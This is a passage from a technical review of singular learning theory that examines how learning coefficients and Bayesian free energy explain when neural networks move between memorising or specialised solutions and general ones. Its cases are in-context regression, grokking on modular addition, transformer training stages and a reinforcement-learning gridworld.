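At intermediate M, the list is long enough that B has the larger λ. A therefore has more posterior weight at smaller sample sizes, and B has more at larger ones. This matches the networks that approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

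With many rules, B's λ is much larger and its advantage in loss is smaller, so the crossing moves to a larger sample size, possibly beyond the end of training.

Increasing the number of sequences n from the same rules favours the specialised solution, whereas increasing the number of rules M keeps the general one favoured up to a larger n. In the power-law example, more data favoured the general solution instead, because the general mechanism was exact and the list of cases never ended.

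### What the estimates of λ show

To test this explanation, Carroll and colleagues used the sampling estimator to estimate λ for the fully trained networks. For networks that ended near the specialised predictor, the estimate rose with M and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of rules where the detour first appears. For networks trained on many rules, the estimates converged to that of the network trained on an unlimited supply of rules. Both results are consistent with the explanation.

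But above 32 rules, the estimate of λ for the specialised solution stopped rising, which nobody predicted. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned only an incomplete approximation to the specialised predictor. If λ is constant, only the shrinking advantage in loss can explain the longer delays. Between 32 and 128 rules, the advantage of the ideal specialised predictor falls by about a fifth, which would increase the critical sample size by about a quarter. The observed minimum, however, moved from step 3,180 to step 14,700, more than four times as late.

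The estimates also have technical weaknesses. The sampler used nβ = 30, whereas setting β = 1/log n would give nβ of about 8 million for the full training set. Carroll and colleagues chose the largest value at which the results did not depend on the step size. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 30 would mean that the sampled weights had an average squared error 1 higher than the trained ones. That is about as large as the difference between the two predictors with 128 rules, so the samples may include weights that implement neither solution. Some chains also had not levelled off at the end of runs with few rules, which tends to make the estimates for the specialised solution too low.

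Estimates during training only partly support the explanation. In networks at the lower end of the intermediate range, λ̂ rose sharply around the time the network moved away from ridge regression, as the explanation requires. With more rules, the rise was weak or absent, though λ̂ also declined in all the networks late in training, which may have hidden a rise.

### Networks that never leave ridge regression

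The crossing equation implies that every network should eventually specialise, but those with 362 or more rules never did. A bound on λ makes a late crossing an unlikely explanation at 362 rules.

After five pairs, the specialised predictor has nearly always found the right rule among the 362. Ridge regression still has at least three of the eight directions undetermined, then two after six pairs and one after seven. Each undetermined direction adds 1 to the expected squared error, so these three predictions alone give the specialised predictor an advantage of about 6, or 0.375 averaged over the sequence. The difference in λ cannot exceed about 1.3 million, which is half the number of parameters. Even at that limit, with the average squared error as the loss, the crossing comes at about 63 million sequences, well before training ends at 153.6 million. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood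 with the true noise variance, summed over the sequence, the advantage is 24 nats and the crossing comes before 1 million.

This calculation assumes that the constant terms are equal and that the network can represent the specialised predictor well. Carroll and colleagues consider the possibility that the network may lack the capacity to do so, and smaller transformers in their experiments did have slightly lower thresholds. They have not ruled this out, although 362 rules have only 2,896 coefficients in total and the network has 2.65 million parameters.

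The other explanations proposed by Carroll and colleagues concern training itself. The transformer might have switched solutions with more steps, but near the threshold its loss on new rules reached its minimum around step 30,000 of 150,000, so it had ample time to switch. The weights may also have become harder to change. In an earlier study of a similar transformer, many internal weights shrank to almost zero at a comparable stage. Finally, gradient training may not follow the posterior here. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open.

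### A formula for the time of the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a different measure of complexity and make numerical predictions. They treat the two ideal predictors as hypotheses and write the log odds of the specialised one against the general one as

γ N^(1−α) (L_g − L_s) − log 2 · (C_s^β − C_g^β)

N is the number of training steps, L_g and L_s are the average losses of the general and specialised predictors on the training distribution, and C_g and C_s are their complexities in bits. The parameters α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks and are unrelated to the sampler settings of the same names.

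The first part of the formula is the evidence from the data, which in Watanabe's formula would grow in proportion to the sample size. Wurgaft and colleagues instead assume that a network learns less from each successive step, in line with the power laws by which loss usually falls during training. α sets how fast the benefit of each step declines, and γ sets the overall scale.

The second part is a prior that favours simple predictors. To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote a program for each predictor, compressed it and any stored data with four standard compressors, and took the smallest result as C. The specialised predictor's program includes the list of rules, so C_s increases with M. The formula omits λ, which would depend on the architecture, so the exponent β converts program length into difficulty for a transformer. The complexity penalty also has no log n factor, so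 it acts like a difference in constant terms.

To turn the odds into predictions, they average the two predictors' outputs, weighting each by its predictor's probability. At even odds, the prediction lies halfway between the two outputs.

They tested this in three settings, with M between 4 and 4,096 in each. The first was linear regression. In the second, called Balls & Urns, each sequence lists balls drawn from one of M urns, and the network must predict the type of the next ball. The specialised predictor works out which known urn the balls came from, and the general predictor uses the proportions of each type seen so far. In the third, the network must classify a noisy item. It can recognise the item from training or copy the label of a similar item in the sequence.

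Across these settings, the experiments covered 72 combinations of sequence length, number of dimensions and network width, with 11 training runs each. For each combination, the three parameters were fitted on 80% of the pairs of N and M, and the rest were kept for testing. In regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The average agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 in Balls & Urns.

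The formula uses only three parameters for 11 runs, but much of its accuracy comes from the two reference predictors. When a network is close to one of them, any formula that picks the right one will do well. Locating the boundary between them is a harder test. To check this, Wurgaft and colleagues measured each network's relative distance from the two predictors, on a scale from 0 at the general one to 1 at the specialised one. The formula's probabilities correlated with these distances at 0.98 to 0.99, although they had not fitted the formula to them.

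Wurgaft and colleagues still had to make some choices by hand to fit the formula. It does not apply at the very start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor, so they set a threshold for when to begin. In three classification conditions, the compressed programs were about the same size even though the networks clearly tended to memorise a few items, so the researchers multiplied the complexity of the general predictor's code by five.

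### How the switching time grows with the number of rules

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of steps at which the network should be halfway between the two predictors:

N* = [log 2 · (C_s^β − C_g^β) / (γ(L_g − L_s))]^(1/(1−α))

Adding rules increases the numerator and reduces the denominator. If the stored rules make up most of C_s, the numerator grows roughly as M^β, so the switching time N* grows at least as fast as M^(β/(1−α)). For illustration, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, doubling M would multiply N* by 2.3. If the advantage in loss also fell by a tenth, the factor would be 2.8.

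Wurgaft and colleagues tested the predicted switch times in Balls & Urns. They trained transformers for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, for 2 million with 256 and for 10 million with 512. The switch time grew faster than the number of urns, as the formula predicts. The last two switches came later than predicted, so the formula is least accurate for the longest runs, which are the ones an extrapolation would start from.

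The result also depended on the learning rate. With a constant rate, some networks stopped approaching the specialised predictor before reaching it. Wurgaft and colleagues lowered the rate gradually in the timing experiment, which brought the networks closer to the predicted path. In regression, this worked with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000. A posterior does not depend on warm-up steps, so the fitted formula partly describes a particular training procedure.

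Width had a more regular effect. Wider networks specialised at higher values of M, and the fitted β fell as width increased, which means a weaker penalty on extra complexity. Carroll and colleagues likewise found a slightly higher threshold in larger networks.

Because of these results, Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the task-diversity threshold only get closer to the general predictor with more training. In regression with 256 and 512 rules, the networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the specialised one, so their relative distance kept rising. This is compatible with what Raventós and colleagues observed, because the distance from ridge regression was still shrinking. Longer runs are needed to settle whether that distance would eventually grow again, as it did with 64 rules. The formula allows the switching time to grow without limit if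 the two predictors become almost identical.

### Other explanations for the loss of general solutions

In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues drew attention to the effect in transformers that classify items. The networks first learned to read labels from the sequence, but later relied on memorised labels and lost the ability to handle new ones. Singh and colleagues asked why the general solution appears at all, since the memorised one is more accurate and its eventual dominance is unsurprising.

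Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy offer an explanation based on learning speed. In their simplified model, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, the network acquires the in-context mechanism faster than it memorises, and a penalty on that mechanism can later cause memorisation to replace it. The general solution therefore only has to be faster for gradient descent to reach, and need not be more degenerate or have a shorter program.

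Bryan Chan and colleagues give an explanation that needs no complexity penalty, in which each solution is preferred while it has the lower loss. When a class has appeared only a few times, copying from the context is more accurate than a poorly learned memory. As examples of the class accumulate, memory becomes more accurate than the imperfect copying mechanism in their model. The same could hold in regression, where a perfect list of rules always beats ridge regression but a half-learned list may not.

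Wurgaft and colleagues point out that general solutions also fade in Balls & Urns, where a one-layer transformer does not use the copying mechanism found in classification. An explanation tied to that mechanism therefore cannot cover every case. Learning speed remains a serious alternative explanation because it could produce the same sequence of solutions in any of these settings. It would also explain why the learning rate and the warm-up matter. To distinguish it from the Bayesian account, an experiment would have to change how quickly a network learns each solution while keeping the losses and values of λ the same, which none of these studies did.

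Mathematical work on simpler networks has not settled the matter. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of transformer attention, needs to train on only a small number of rules to come close to well-tuned ridge regression. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) calculates the full course of training for a similar layer with 110 trainable weights. With 10 training sequences, the error on new rules rises during training while the training error falls almost to zero. With 100 sequences, the error on new rules falls throughout.

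In Bai and Huang's model, every training sequence has its own rule, so n and M are equal and their opposing effects cannot be separated. The layer's predictions are also linear in its weights, so the loss has a single minimum when large weights are penalised. A general and a specialised solution therefore cannot exist as separate minima, and the model cannot show one replacing the other.

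## General solutions that compete with memorisation at equal training loss

In the regression experiments, the general solution fitted the training distribution less well than the specialised one. On other tasks, a network can fit its training set perfectly either by memorising the answers or by learning a rule that also covers unseen questions. The two free energies then have equal loss terms, so their comparison depends on the learning coefficient λ and the constant term.

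### Grokking on modular addition

The standard example is modular addition, in which sums are reduced modulo a number p, as in the lookup-table example. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on this task with p = 113, which gives 113² = 12,769 possible questions. They trained each network on a random subset of the questions and tested it on the rest. In a run picked at random, the network answered every training question correctly by step 200, but its test loss had risen. The test loss did not start to fall until step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalised well. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2021.

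Neel Nanda and colleagues later identified the algorithm that such a network ends up with. For each possible answer c, the network adds up the values of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for a few whole-number frequencies k. It first turns a and b into sines and cosines, then combines these into the sine and cosine of the sum, and finally compares the result with each c. For the right answer every cosine equals 1. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 at k = 1, which is hard to tell from 1, but −0.61 at k = 40, so a handful of frequencies together single out the right answer. Nothing in the algorithm depends on which questions were in the training set. Varma and colleagues concede that nobody understands the memorising algorithm in similar detail.

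### A crossing without a difference in loss

Let Δλ and Δc be the general solution's values minus the memorising solution's. With equal losses, the free energy gap is Δλ log n + Δc, and it is zero at

n = exp(−Δc/Δλ)

Suppose the general solution has a λ that is 2 lower and a constant term that is 10 nats higher (Δλ = −2, Δc = 10). The two solutions then have equal posterior mass at n = e⁵, or about 148 examples. The memorising solution has more below that number, and the general one has more above it.

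A crossing requires Δλ and Δc to have opposite signs. If the general solution has the larger λ and the smaller constant term, it leads only at small n.

The crossing is far more sensitive to errors here than in the earlier examples, because n depends exponentially on Δc/Δλ. Raising Δc from 10 to 12 moves the crossing from 148 to 403 examples, and halving Δλ instead moves it to about 22,000. Even the log log n term matters, since the crossing falls to about 72 if the general solution's multiplicity is one higher. The shift is also slow. The odds go from 10:1 for memorising to 10:1 for the general solution as n rises from 47 to 469, whereas in the polygon example the same shift took an increase in n of only about 50%.

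If both solutions give the same answers to all the training questions, there are none of the chance differences in fit that disrupted the comparison between Nagayasu and Watanabe's equally good curves.

### What the sample size means for a fixed training set

The two solutions have equal loss only on the training questions. Over all 12,769 questions, the memorising solution has a much higher loss, so the ordinary tradeoff between loss and λ applies. To keep the losses equal, we have to treat the training set as the whole distribution. Then n is the number of random draws, with replacement, from the D distinct training questions. This leaves open whether training steps can stand in for n.

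Changing D alters the distribution and therefore the λ of the memorising solution, whereas changing n does not. D corresponds to M in the earlier example with equally frequent cases, where the general mechanism could lead only if M exceeded λ_g/λ_h. The data thresholds found in modular addition experiments are thresholds in D, so they do not test the formula n = exp(−Δc/Δλ).

The formula also assumes that the loss has a minimum. Varma and colleagues prove that a network with perfect training accuracy can always lower its log loss by scaling up its outputs, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Penalising large weights or training on squared error instead restores a minimum.

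### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by the size of the weights. They call a solution efficient if it produces large outputs, and so confident answers, with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Weight decay adds a penalty on this norm to the training loss. Once the network fits the training set, training can still lower the combined loss by strengthening the more efficient solution and weakening the other. Memorising another question requires more weight, while the general solution already answers it. They therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the two solutions are equally efficient.

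To measure the weight norm needed for memorising alone, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To isolate the general solution, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the trigonometric functions accounted for more than 95% of the output. For a given output on the right answer, the weight norm rose with the number of training examples in the memorising networks and stayed level in the general ones. The norm also varied widely between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks had smaller norms than the general ones.

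Varma and colleagues ran two further experiments on the threshold. In the first, they trained networks on all 12,769 questions until the networks answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, the networks lost the general solution and test accuracy fell almost to zero, although training accuracy stayed at 100%. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The subsets ranged from 390 to 1,494 questions, and final test accuracy was about 70% for subsets of 800 to 1,000. Changing the strength of weight decay hardly changed the subset size at which ungrokking occurred, as they had predicted, because weight decay penalises both solutions in the same way. They also saw ungrokking in many of nine other tasks.

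In the second experiment, they looked for networks that end up with a mixture of the two solutions, an outcome they call semi-grokking. They trained 200 randomly initialised networks on 1,500 to 2,050 questions, and at least six finished with clearly intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for a long time before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 questions remained near 55% for ten million passes through the data, then rose to 100%.

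The two experiments give different thresholds. One network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 questions to reach 70%, more than twice as many as in ungrokking. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights affect which version of each solution the network finds. They also found that, on small subsets, networks starting from the general solution reached a lower training loss than those starting from random weights. Some of the difference between the thresholds therefore arises because training from random weights failed to find the best available solution.

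In a small simulation, efficiency determined whether the general solution replaced memorisation, but the delay seen in grokking also required the general solution to be learned more slowly. The simulation has two fixed lookup tables, one right on all questions and one right only on the training questions, and gradient descent adjusts the strength of each. When the general table had half the memorising table's norm and learned more slowly, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it had twice the norm, the general table's strength never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell immediately.

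### How much data the general features need

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives a data threshold without comparing the efficiency of solutions. It studies networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error. At first the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features, which barely change. The error signal then starts to train each hidden neuron separately, moving it towards a peak of an energy function that depends on the data. If neurons square their input and the training set contains every question, each peak for modular addition with odd p is a wave of a single frequency, as in the general algorithm.

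Tian proves that these peaks survive with high probability when the training set contains on the order of p log p randomly chosen questions. The required fraction of all p² questions therefore shrinks as (log p)/p. For p = 113, p log p is 534, or 4% of the questions, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so 534 is not a prediction of the critical dataset size. In his experiments with 2,048 hidden neurons, the boundary between memorising and generalising followed the predicted curve as p changed.

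Near the boundary, both kinds of peak can exist, and the learning rate can determine which one training reaches. With p = 127 and 3,225 training questions, about five times p log p, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to the general solution, while 0.005 led to a solution that did not generalise. A Bayesian posterior has no learning rate, so a critical sample size cannot explain this result. Tian's theorem establishes when gradient training can find and keep the general features, and they need not have the lower free energy for this to happen.

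He also calculates that, in an idealised version with complex weights, 2p − 2 neurons are enough to solve the task exactly, compared with p² if each neuron stores one question. For p = 113, these counts are 224 and 12,769. However, the second count assumes an explicit table of all questions, whereas the networks memorise by fitting random features, which requires at most roughly one neuron per training question.

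### Weight norm and degeneracy

In Varma and colleagues' theory, training penalises weight norm, which λ does not measure. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1. Multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the network's outputs and λ unchanged but raises the squared norm from 2 to about 100. Conversely, the losses w² and w⁴ have different λ values, although the norm is zero at both minima.

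The norm also enters the free energy in a different place. With a fixed normal prior, as in the polygon calculation, half the squared norm is part of the constant term. Weight decay added to the average loss is equivalent to a prior that becomes stronger as n grows, and its contribution is

(nα/2) × (difference in squared norm)

where α is the strength of the decay. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, a difference of 20 in squared norm is worth 10 nats. This term grows in proportion to n, so at large n it outweighs any difference in λ log n.

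We cannot infer λ_g/λ_h from the critical dataset size. A memorising solution may well need both a larger norm and a larger λ for each additional question, but the experiments measured only the norm. The critical size hardly depended on weight decay, which favours an explanation by norm alone. If degeneracy had contributed much, weaker decay should have given it more influence and changed the critical size, unless the memorising solution's norm and λ happened to overtake the general solution's at the same dataset size. But networks can grok without any weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent has an effect similar to weight decay's.

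### Estimates of λ on modular arithmetic

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) used the sampling method of Lau and colleagues to estimate λ for networks trained on this task. Their estimates for networks that had generalised grew linearly with p. The estimates during training were harder to interpret. A reader pointed out that the test loss turned sharply downwards after the first five checkpoints, with no corresponding turn in the λ curve. The rise in λ at that stage could have reflected only the falling training loss.

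Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked the estimate through training in more detail. Their networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their input, and trained on about 1,123 of the 2,809 questions for p = 53 (40%). Averaged over 100 random starts, the estimate rose to a peak while the networks were memorising, then fell as validation accuracy rose and training accuracy stayed flat. The sampler used only training data. The curves were similar for other values of p, network widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

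The fall in the estimated λ is what we would expect if the general solution has the smaller λ. But Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and it rose and fell with λ until grokking was over. The two separated only afterwards, when λ continued to fall and the trace rose. We therefore cannot tell from the estimate whether the fall during the transition reflects greater degeneracy or lower curvature.

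The absolute values of the λ estimates are not usable either. For the same trained network, estimates varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's step size and its pull towards the starting weights. The sampler also used nβ = 30. At that setting, a true λ of 27,000 would imply an average rise in loss of about 900. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of at most 1 on this task, so samples with losses that high could not be near the trained solution. Cullen and colleagues therefore compare only estimates made with the same settings. These comparisons can suggest the sign of Δλ but not its size.

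*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with p = 53, again on 40% of the questions, and 168 grokked. His hypothesis, adapted from a law of chemical reaction rates, is that the logarithm of the delay is linear in the difference between the free energy before and after grokking. The fitted line sloped downwards but explained little of the variation. He regards the slope as consistent with the hypothesis, but the published formula implies an upward slope if its temperature factor is positive. The chemical law also depends on the barrier between two states, not the difference between them, and he leaves the barrier to future work.

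Lakkapragada's tests on simpler models suggest that the estimates were too low. For linear networks of limited rank, the coefficients of the fitted curve were 13 to 14% below the theoretical ones. For polynomials, the estimates fell below half the number of coefficients, especially when the inputs came from a short interval. A plausible explanation is that high powers of small numbers are tiny, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and the sampler misses them. Lakkapragada instead argues that different polynomials can coincide on such an interval, but polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere.

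He also mentions an opposite result from fitting sine waves, where a wide ReLU network that memorised had a smaller estimated λ than a linear model that generalised. But the two models have different architectures, so they are not competing solutions in the same weight space.

### Testing the formulas for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ in their networks, and these formulas avoid the problems of sampling. They describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a larger λ to a general one with a smaller λ. But taken at face value, the formulas give the general solution the larger λ in their main experiment, which used p = 53 and K = 1,024 neurons.

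In the memorising formula, the first layer is frozen at its random starting weights and only the output layer can vary. λ is then p/2 times the number of independent features in the hidden layer. Cullen and colleagues bound λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,783 and 27,136. The upper value is correct here because sums of squared neurons can produce any function of the two input numbers, so the 1,024 random neurons supply 1,024 independent features.

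For the general solution, they assume that all K neurons are active and in general position. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying the input weights by t and dividing the output weights by t² changes nothing, which removes one direction. So

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

which is 80,896. This is almost half the network's 162,816 weights, the maximum possible, and three times the memorising value. Cullen and colleagues do not compare the two numbers, although they present the formulas as a quantitative distinction between the solutions.

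The numbers are not directly comparable, because one calculation varies only the 54,272 output weights and the other varies all the weights. With the other weights frozen, the network cannot fit the training set exactly, since it has only 1,024 features for about 1,123 questions. A memorising solution with zero loss must also adjust the first layer, and the constraints on that layer then count towards its λ.

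A more serious problem is that the general formula assumes any two different quadratic functions have different losses. Each input consists of 106 entries with exactly two ones, one for each number, so many different quadratic functions give identical outputs on every question. For a smooth set of zero-loss solutions, λ is at most half the number of outputs the network has to match. This limit is about 29,760 for the 1,123 training questions with 53 outputs each. Even for all 2,809 questions it is 74,438, still below 80,896.

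The table compares these values.

| Solution | Assumption | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | First layer frozen, lower bound | 2,783 |
| Memorising | First layer frozen, 1,024 independent features | 27,136 |
| General | 1,024 active neurons in general position | 80,896 |
| General | 343 effective neurons | 27,097 |
| General | 104 effective neurons | 8,216 |
| Any smooth zero-loss solution | Loss measured on the 1,123 training questions | at most 29,760 |

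Taking the limit into account makes the comparison more favourable to Cullen and colleagues' account. If the memorising solution keeps nearly random features, its λ lies between 27,136 and 29,760 once the first layer can vary. The general solution's λ can then be at most about 2,600 higher than the memorising solution's, and could be far lower.

How much lower λ is depends on how many neurons the solution uses. Cullen and colleagues call 80,896 a generic reference value and say that a solution with fewer effective neurons has a lower λ, given by replacing K in the formula with the effective number. The formula gives a λ below 27,136 for 343 or fewer effective neurons. Tian's idealised solution would need 2p − 2 = 104 neurons.

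However, if the other 920 neurons have zero output weights but keep random input weights, any change to their output weights changes the network's answers. This alone constrains 920 × 53 directions, so λ is at least half that number, or 24,380. λ can fall to 8,216 only if the idle neurons' input weights shrink as well. Even then, the formula describes a network with 104 neurons, and nobody has calculated how much the idle neurons add to λ in a network with 1,024.

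For a given p, the estimated λ of the trained networks also grew in proportion to their width, although all of them generalised. The measurements therefore give no sign that a fixed, small number of neurons implements the general solution. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is more than a narrow one with redundant neurons added. The general solution could still be simpler than the memorising one, but only if the effective number of neurons grew with the width while staying below about a third of it, or if the idle neurons accounted for the growth in λ without cancelling that advantage.

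## Judging whether gradient training follows the Bayesian prediction

The free energy formula describes how posterior mass moves as the sample grows. Gradient training instead moves a single set of weights step by step, often on a fixed dataset. Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers behind the polygon experiments, said in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that nobody has rigorously justified the step from the Bayesian process to training. One can only assume that the two are similar, derive predictions and test them.

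### Sample size, training steps and noise

The posterior depends on the sample size n. The result of a training run also depends on the number of steps and the noise level, or temperature, which is how strongly randomness moves the weights. In their gradient runs, Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 fixed examples, in batches of 20, for 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps. The posterior given those examples stays the same throughout, so if the network changes solution during such a run, a growing n cannot be the cause.

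If every batch contains new examples, S steps with batches of B examples use BS examples, so we can compare the network with the posterior at n = BS. The comparison is loose because the posterior weighs all BS examples equally, whereas each gradient step uses only the current batch, and earlier examples affect it only through the current weights.

Levine explains why training with Gaussian noise of the right size, as in the SGLD sampler, amounts to sampling. In the long run, the weights visit each region in proportion to exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adds no such noise and gets its randomness from the choice of batches instead.

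Near a minimum, we can compare the two in a single direction. Let h be the curvature, η the learning rate and c the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. After many steps at a constant, small η, SGD fluctuates around the minimum with a variance of about ηc/(2Bh). The posterior variance is 1/(nβh). They agree if

nβ = 2B/(ηc)

So if c had the same value in every direction, constant-step SGD would sample from a posterior around that minimum. With B = 20, η = 0.005 and c = 1, nβ would be 8,000 regardless of the dataset's size, and doubling the learning rate would halve nβ.

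In fact c varies between directions. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the network can reproduce the true distribution, c equals h at the best weights. SGD then has the same variance, η/(2B), in every curved direction, and each direction adds ηh/(4B) to the average loss. Under the posterior, each curved direction adds 1/(2nβ) whatever its curvature, so the posterior's excess loss measures λ. SGD's excess loss measures total curvature instead, so a direction with h = 1 adds 100 times as much to it as one with h = 0.01, although each adds 1/2 to λ. Batch noise is zero in directions that never change the network's outputs, so it does not move SGD along the directions that make a solution degenerate.

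All this concerns movement around one minimum. To follow the posterior from one solution to another, training must also cross the region between them. If noise alone must carry the weights over a barrier, the waiting time grows as exp(nβ × the barrier's height). At nβ = 8,000, a barrier of 0.002 in the loss multiplies the waiting time by about nine million. Levine cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of one Bayesian update rule, but this does not guarantee that a training run of realistic length will cross the barrier.

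### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues make a weaker claim than that training samples from the posterior. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training moves from solution A to solution B, B also overtakes A in the posterior at some sample size. They do not claim the converse. A Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two solutions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

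The hypothesis does not specify when a transition should happen during training. Training lowers the loss, so if the constant terms are equal, a crossing exists as long as λ rises by more than about 2.7 times the drop in loss. This threshold is small for the polygons, so in practice the hypothesis predicts that λ rises at every transition. This prediction can fail, but any theory in which networks learn simple solutions first makes a similar one.

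To test this, they started SGD from a square with a little random noise added to the weights, so that training would pass through high-loss solutions early. Besides their main example, they show seven runs with a transition, taken from 30 random seeds. In each, the loss stayed level near the value of a known polygon, then dropped while the estimate of λ jumped. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus again matched known solutions, and those with lower loss had higher estimates of λ. The estimates were negative for the most degenerate solutions, so only the order of the estimates is informative.

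Chen and colleagues list eight transitions. The free energy curves indicate a Bayesian counterpart for six of them. The other two connect variants of the square with several strongly negative biases. Their curves would cross at such small n that a slight error in λ or the constant terms could change whether they cross at all, so Chen and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive. The sequences also follow the rule that each transition must lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The loss falls by 0.018 to 0.029 per unit from the square with one positive bias to the 5-gon, depending on the value of λ used for the square, and by 0.0046 from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon.

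However, training on 1,000 examples took some networks from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, although the calculated crossing is at about 1,594. At 1,000 examples, the formula still gives the 5-gon an advantage of 3.4 nats, or about 30 to 1. The training runs fit the hypothesis as stated, but none of the eight transitions leads to a 6-gon, even though the posterior at that sample size consists mainly of 6-gons. Chen and colleagues never saw a 5-gon become a 6-gon in training, and suggest that the move may be very unlikely at any one step.

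### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for transitions in two larger networks. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression, with a new rule for every sequence. They estimated λ throughout training, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it was briefly flat.

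This analysis divided the language model's training into five stages. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage, and common longer sequences in the second. During the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The regression model first learned the best prediction that ignores the context, then learned from the context, and finally specialised to the training distribution. Most stages coincided with a recognisable change of this sort, and other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries.

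The estimate of λ rose in some stages and fell in others, and the falling stages are a difficulty for the antecedent hypothesis. If the loss also falls, a Bayesian counterpart to such a stage would require a constant term that favours the earlier solution. Hoogland and colleagues note that such lower-order terms may affect the competition between solutions. The network may instead keep the same solution while its weights drift towards a more degenerate version of it.

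They describe the link to Bayesian learning as an analogy that motivated their method. They also apply the estimator to checkpoints that are not minima, where λ is not strictly defined, and they needed a sufficiently strong pull towards the trained weights to get stable estimates. The results are good evidence that λ̂ detects internal changes in a network, but they do not test the crossing equation, since a test would require a predicted sample size. Murfet told Filan that λ̂ can be useful whether or not SGD resembles the posterior, because it measures how the loss responds when the weights move.

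### Reinforcement learning in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with the regret G, which is the best achievable expected reward minus the agent's own. The data are n trajectories, each a complete record of one episode, and a generalised posterior is proportional to exp(−nGₙ(w)) φ(w), where Gₙ estimates the regret. The trajectories may come from earlier versions of the agent, so the estimate weights each trajectory by its probability under w divided by its probability under the version that produced it.

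They prove that

F = nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n + a term that grows more slowly than log n

The proof assumes that no trajectory has a higher reward than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. For policies that are only locally optimal, as those early in training would be, the proof also needs a version of the relatively finite variance condition, which has to be verified separately. The critical n also depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward doubles the regret and roughly halves the critical n. The theorem concerns the generalised posterior, and the paper leaves its relation to SGD open.

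Elliott and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through an 11 × 11 grid to a piece of cheese, with a larger reward for arriving sooner. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, the regret fell sharply and λ̂ rose. Over 25 runs, the mean λ̂ for the three policies was 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. They chose the main setting because it gave the largest share of runs with both transitions.

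The ranking of these estimates is more credible than their sizes. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means the sampled policies had an average regret 0.33 higher than the final trained policy's. The corner-seeking policy, which the final policy replaced, has a regret of about 0.37 by a rough calculation, so the sampled policies were nearly as bad on average.

Elliott and colleagues also varied two settings and fitted a formula to the training step at which the corner-seeking policy appeared:

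−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

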